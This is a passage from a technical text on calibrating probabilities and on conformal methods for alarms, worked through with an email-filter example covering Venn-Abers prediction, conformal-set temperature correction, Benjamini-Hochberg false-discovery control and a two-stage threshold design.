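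But the smaller sets covered the classes less evenly, as the last column of the table shows. Dabah and Tirer therefore recommend using two temperatures. The first makes the probabilities shown to users as accurate as possible, and the second is used only in the conformal method, where it sets the balance between small sets and even coverage. The data used to fit the first temperature can also be used to estimate how each choice of the second would perform, without using the conformal calibration set.

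### What calibration can promise without assumptions

A conformal guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the data distribution. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) asked whether a calibrated probability can have the same kind of guarantee. For a two-class score S, they compared three properties, each required to hold with probability at least 1 − α.

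- *Approximate calibration*: S is within ε of the real frequency P(Y = 1 | S).
- *Confidence interval*: a range computed from S contains that frequency.
- *Prediction set*: a set computed from S, which may be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, contains the label Y itself.

Approximately calibrated scores and valid intervals for the real frequency are nearly interchangeable. If scores are within 0.05 of the real frequency, a score of 0.8 means that the frequency is between 0.75 and 0.85. Conversely, the midpoints of valid intervals can serve as new scores, whose maximum error ε is half the width of the widest interval.

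The link to prediction sets is more surprising. If scores are continuous and the intervals have to be valid for every possible data distribution, they must also contain the actual label, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. To see why, imagine a mail server where every email has a 50% chance of being harmful, whatever its score. On a second server, someone flipped a coin in advance for every possible score, so that all emails with a given score are harmful or all are legitimate. No continuous score appears twice in a calibration set, so data from the two servers look the same. A valid interval has to contain 0.5 on the first server and the coin's result on the second. It must therefore contain both values at least 1 − 2α of the time, which makes its average width at least

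0.5 × (1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α.

At α = 10%, the average width is at least 0.4 however much calibration data is used, so no method can guarantee every user that its probabilities are less than 20 percentage points from the real frequencies. This limit applies to any correction that gives different scores different probabilities, including temperature scaling and Platt scaling.

The result concerns guarantees, but temperature scaling often works well in practice, as it did for the image classifiers of 2017. Real emails with scores of 0.81 and 0.82 usually carry similar risks, unlike those on the coin-flip server. However, a team that relies on this similarity assumes something about its data that a conformal alarm does not require.

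Binning avoids the limit because it estimates only a few frequencies. Every email in a bin gets the same probability, which is the share of harmful emails among the calibration emails in that bin. With B bins, Gupta and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − α, the error in every bin b is at most

√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N,

where N is the number of calibration emails in the bin and V is the variance of their labels. With ten bins, α = 10% and a bin in which 20% of emails are harmful, this is about 6 points for 1,000 emails and 1.5 points for 10,000. To avoid nearly empty bins, they use one part of the calibration data to choose boundaries that split the scores evenly and another to estimate the frequencies.

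Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simpler bound for the whole model. With K bins and n calibration cases, the expected ECE is at most √(K/(2n)), or about 2.2% for ten bins and 10,000 cases. The bound holds however bad the original scores are, but an alarm built on the binned probabilities can use only a few thresholds.

### Venn-Abers prediction

*Venn-Abers prediction* obtains a guarantee from isotonic regression by giving two probabilities instead of one. The calibration set contains both legitimate and harmful emails, with labels. The method adds a new email to this set, labelled legitimate, fits isotonic regression, and records the probability p₀ that the fit assigns to the new email. It then repeats the fit with the new email labelled harmful and records p₁.

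The five emails in the earlier isotonic example have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth are harmful. A new email scores 0.6. If it is labelled legitimate, it joins the emails at 0.4 and 0.5 in a group with one harmful email out of three, so p₀ = 0.33. If it is labelled harmful, it fits the upward order without merging, so p₁ = 1. The output is the pair 0.33 and 1.

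Plain isotonic regression gave the lowest-scoring email a 0 probability of being harmful, based on one legitimate email. For a new email scored 0.1, Venn-Abers prediction gives two probabilities, 0 and 0.5, and the wide gap between them reflects the lack of evidence. The gap narrows with more data. If the new email joins a group of 200, of which 40 are harmful, the probabilities are 40/201 and 41/201, or 19.9% and 20.4%.

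The exact guarantee is

P(Y = 1 | p_Y) = p_Y,

where p_Y is p₀ if the email turns out to be legitimate and p₁ if it turns out to be harmful. In other words, the probability from the fit with the correct label is perfectly calibrated. The proof needs only exchangeability. Isotonic regression gives every email in a group the group's share of harmful emails, and once the new email has its correct label, it is equally likely to be any member of its group.

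The user does not know which fit had the correct label, so neither number is guaranteed to be calibrated on its own. The gap between them shows how much one more label can change the estimate, and a wide gap usually means that the calibration set has few similar emails. The two numbers are not a confidence interval for this email's chance of being harmful. A filter with uninformative scores might give every email a pair like 1.00% and 1.01%, even though an expert could easily identify most of the harmful ones.

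The guarantee for Venn-Abers prediction is for two classes, and extending the method to more classes by handling them one at a time can work poorly. In a 2025 comparison on CIFAR-100, this extension reduced a network's ECE from 14.2% to 8.1%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 2.9%.

Van der Laan and Alaa (2024, 2025) combine Venn-Abers calibration with conformal prediction. Their 2024 method extends Venn-Abers calibration from yes-or-no outcomes to numerical ones and gives each case a calibrated prediction with an interval around it. The coverage guarantee holds among cases that share the same prediction, which is stronger than coverage averaged over all cases.

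### Using conformal sets to correct probabilities

That 2025 comparison comes from *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, by Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues. Their method reverses the usual order by building a conformal set first and using it to correct the probabilities. For each new input, it searches for a temperature at which the probabilities of the classes in that input's set add up to 1 − α.

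Suppose the coverage target is 90% and the conformal set for the email with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 is {legitimate, advertising}. These two classes have a total probability of 0.85, so the filter is slightly underconfident about the set. A temperature of about 0.79 raises the total to 0.90 and changes the four probabilities to 0.61, 0.29, 0.07 and 0.03. For another email, whose set starts with a total of 0.99, the temperature would be above 1.

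Readers can now add up the class probabilities from the largest down until they reach 90%, and the resulting set will contain the true class at least 90% of the time on average. This is guaranteed only for the chosen α, and only if some temperature makes the probabilities in the conformal set sum to exactly 1 − α. No temperature can do so when the set contains more than a share 1 − α of all the classes. For example, if the set contains 95 of 100 classes and the target is 90%, the sum stays at 0.95 or more even at a very high temperature. The method leaves the probabilities unchanged when the conformal set contains every class or none. It also does not guarantee that the 0.61 for "legitimate" is correct.

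Kazantsev and colleagues fitted each correction on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, using ten random splits. The target coverage was 95% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on iNaturalist21, which has photographs of 10,000 species. In the table, "coverage error" is the difference between the target and actual coverage of sets built by adding classes in order, starting with the most probable. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

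| Method | CIFAR-100, ECE | CIFAR-100, coverage error | iNaturalist21, ECE | iNaturalist21, coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.17 | 8.09 | 49.73 | 9.61 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.85 | 1.42 | 13.16 | 4.64 |
| Isotonic regression | 5.93 | 2.27 | 26.43 | 40.01 |
| Correction from conformal sets | 4.26 | 0.33 | 7.45 | 0.18 |

The new method had the lowest coverage error of the four on both datasets, as expected of a method designed to minimize that error. Its ECE was worse than that of temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 but better on iNaturalist21. The advantage on iNaturalist21 is less certain because temperature scaling's ECE varied between splits with a standard deviation of 8.35 points, and temperature scaling had a slightly better average log loss. Isotonic regression did badly on iNaturalist21 because it needs a separate fit for each class, and even five calibration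 photographs per species would mean 50,000 labelled images.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

An analyst with a queue of flagged emails usually wants to know how many of the alarms are false. The *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false, is closer to this than the false-alarm rate is. The share counts as zero when there are no alarms. In the running example, 55% of the alarms were false at a 1% false-alarm rate.

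The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* keeps the FDR at or below a target α for a batch of m cases. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the first k cases. The following example applies it to ten emails with a 10% target.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | Yes |
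| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.15 or more | 0.06 to 0.10 | No |

The procedure flags four emails. The second exceeds its own limit but is still flagged because the fourth is within its limit. A threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate would also have flagged the fifth.

The limits are based on an estimate of how many alarms are false. If all ten emails were legitimate, an average of about 0.4 emails would have p-values of 0.04 or less. Four emails do, so about one in ten of these alarms should be false. The same calculation for the 10,000 emails in the running example gives about 100 false alarms at a threshold of 0.01. That is 56% of the 179 alarms, so the procedure would need a much stricter threshold to reach 10%.

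Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee originally required independent p-values, but conformal p-values from one calibration set all depend on the same scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that these p-values tend to be too high or too low together, and that the guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence. The proof assumes that all the cases are independent, that the legitimate emails come from the same distribution as the calibration emails, and that no two scores are equal.

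Large batches need large calibration sets. To flag 80 of 10,000 emails at a 10% target, the procedure needs p-values of at most 0.0008, which requires at least 1,249 legitimate calibration emails. To flag only one of the 10,000, it would need at least 99,999.

An FDR of 10% describes the alarms as a group, so a particular alarm can have less than a 90% chance of being correct. Suppose a batch produces 100 alarms. The 60 most suspicious are all correct, and 10 of the other 40 are false. The share of false alarms is 10% overall but 25% among those 40. Whether the procedure flags an email also depends on the rest of the batch. If the email with a p-value of 0.030 had arrived among nine emails with p-values above 0.15, the procedure would not have flagged it.

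Batches that contain only legitimate email are a more serious problem, because every alarm in them is false. The procedure still meets a 10% target because it raises no alarm in at least 90% of such batches, and each of those counts as having a false-alarm proportion of zero. A company that receives almost no harmful mail could therefore find that nearly all its alarms over a year were false, even though the guarantee held for every batch. Calibrated probabilities would have shown the analyst that most of these alarms were likely to be false, but estimating those probabilities would have required labelled harmful emails and an up-to-date base rate.

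### A two-stage design

An operator who wants good detection and a controlled false-alarm rate can use probabilities to rank the cases and a separate conformal step to set the threshold. E-valuator, the agent monitor described earlier, works this way.

For any given false-alarm rate, flagging the cases with the highest true probability of harm catches the largest share of harmful cases. Good estimates of this probability therefore improve detection, especially when they combine several signals. Suppose a text classifier gives two emails a score of 0.6, but one comes from a supplier used for ten years and the other from a domain registered yesterday. A model that uses both the text and the sender might estimate a 5% chance of harm for the first and 40% for the second. Correcting the text score alone would still give both emails the same probability.

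The conformal step then sets a threshold on these probabilities, using fresh legitimate emails. The design needs four sets of data.

| Data | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Labelled harmful and legitimate emails | Train the scoring model |
| Probability set | Labelled emails of both kinds, in their usual proportions | Turn scores and other signals into probabilities |
| Threshold set | Legitimate emails only | Set the alarm threshold |
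| Test set | Labelled emails of both kinds | Measure calibration, false alarms and detections |

If the data used to calibrate probabilities contains too few harmful emails, the team can add more and then adjust the odds to reflect the real base rate.

The threshold set has to stay separate from the probability set for the same reason it has to stay separate from the training set. In an extreme case, a flexible correction could memorize 999 legitimate emails and give each a probability of 0. A threshold computed from those same emails would be 0, and every new legitimate email with a probability above 0 would raise an alarm. The same applies to any decision based on the results, such as which signals to combine or which of several corrections to keep. The team should make these choices with the probability set and use the threshold set only once everything else is fixed.

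Using the same emails to fit probabilities and set the threshold is harmless in a few cases. A two-class temperature fitted on the threshold set cannot change which emails raise an alarm. Venn-Abers prediction can fit and calibrate on the same emails because it refits with each new email included, which treats old and new emails alike. But this requires two fits for every new email, and most teams will find it easier to set aside more data.

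If analysts also see a prediction set for each flagged email, those sets need their own calibration. Sets with 90% coverage over all mail can have much lower coverage among flagged emails, which are often the difficult ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to restore the 90% coverage by computing the prediction sets' threshold only from calibration emails that the same rule would have flagged. The legitimate emails in the threshold set are not enough, because the prediction sets must also cover harmful emails. At a 1% false-alarm rate and a 1% base rate, a random sample of 10,000 labelled emails would provide about 179 flagged ones.
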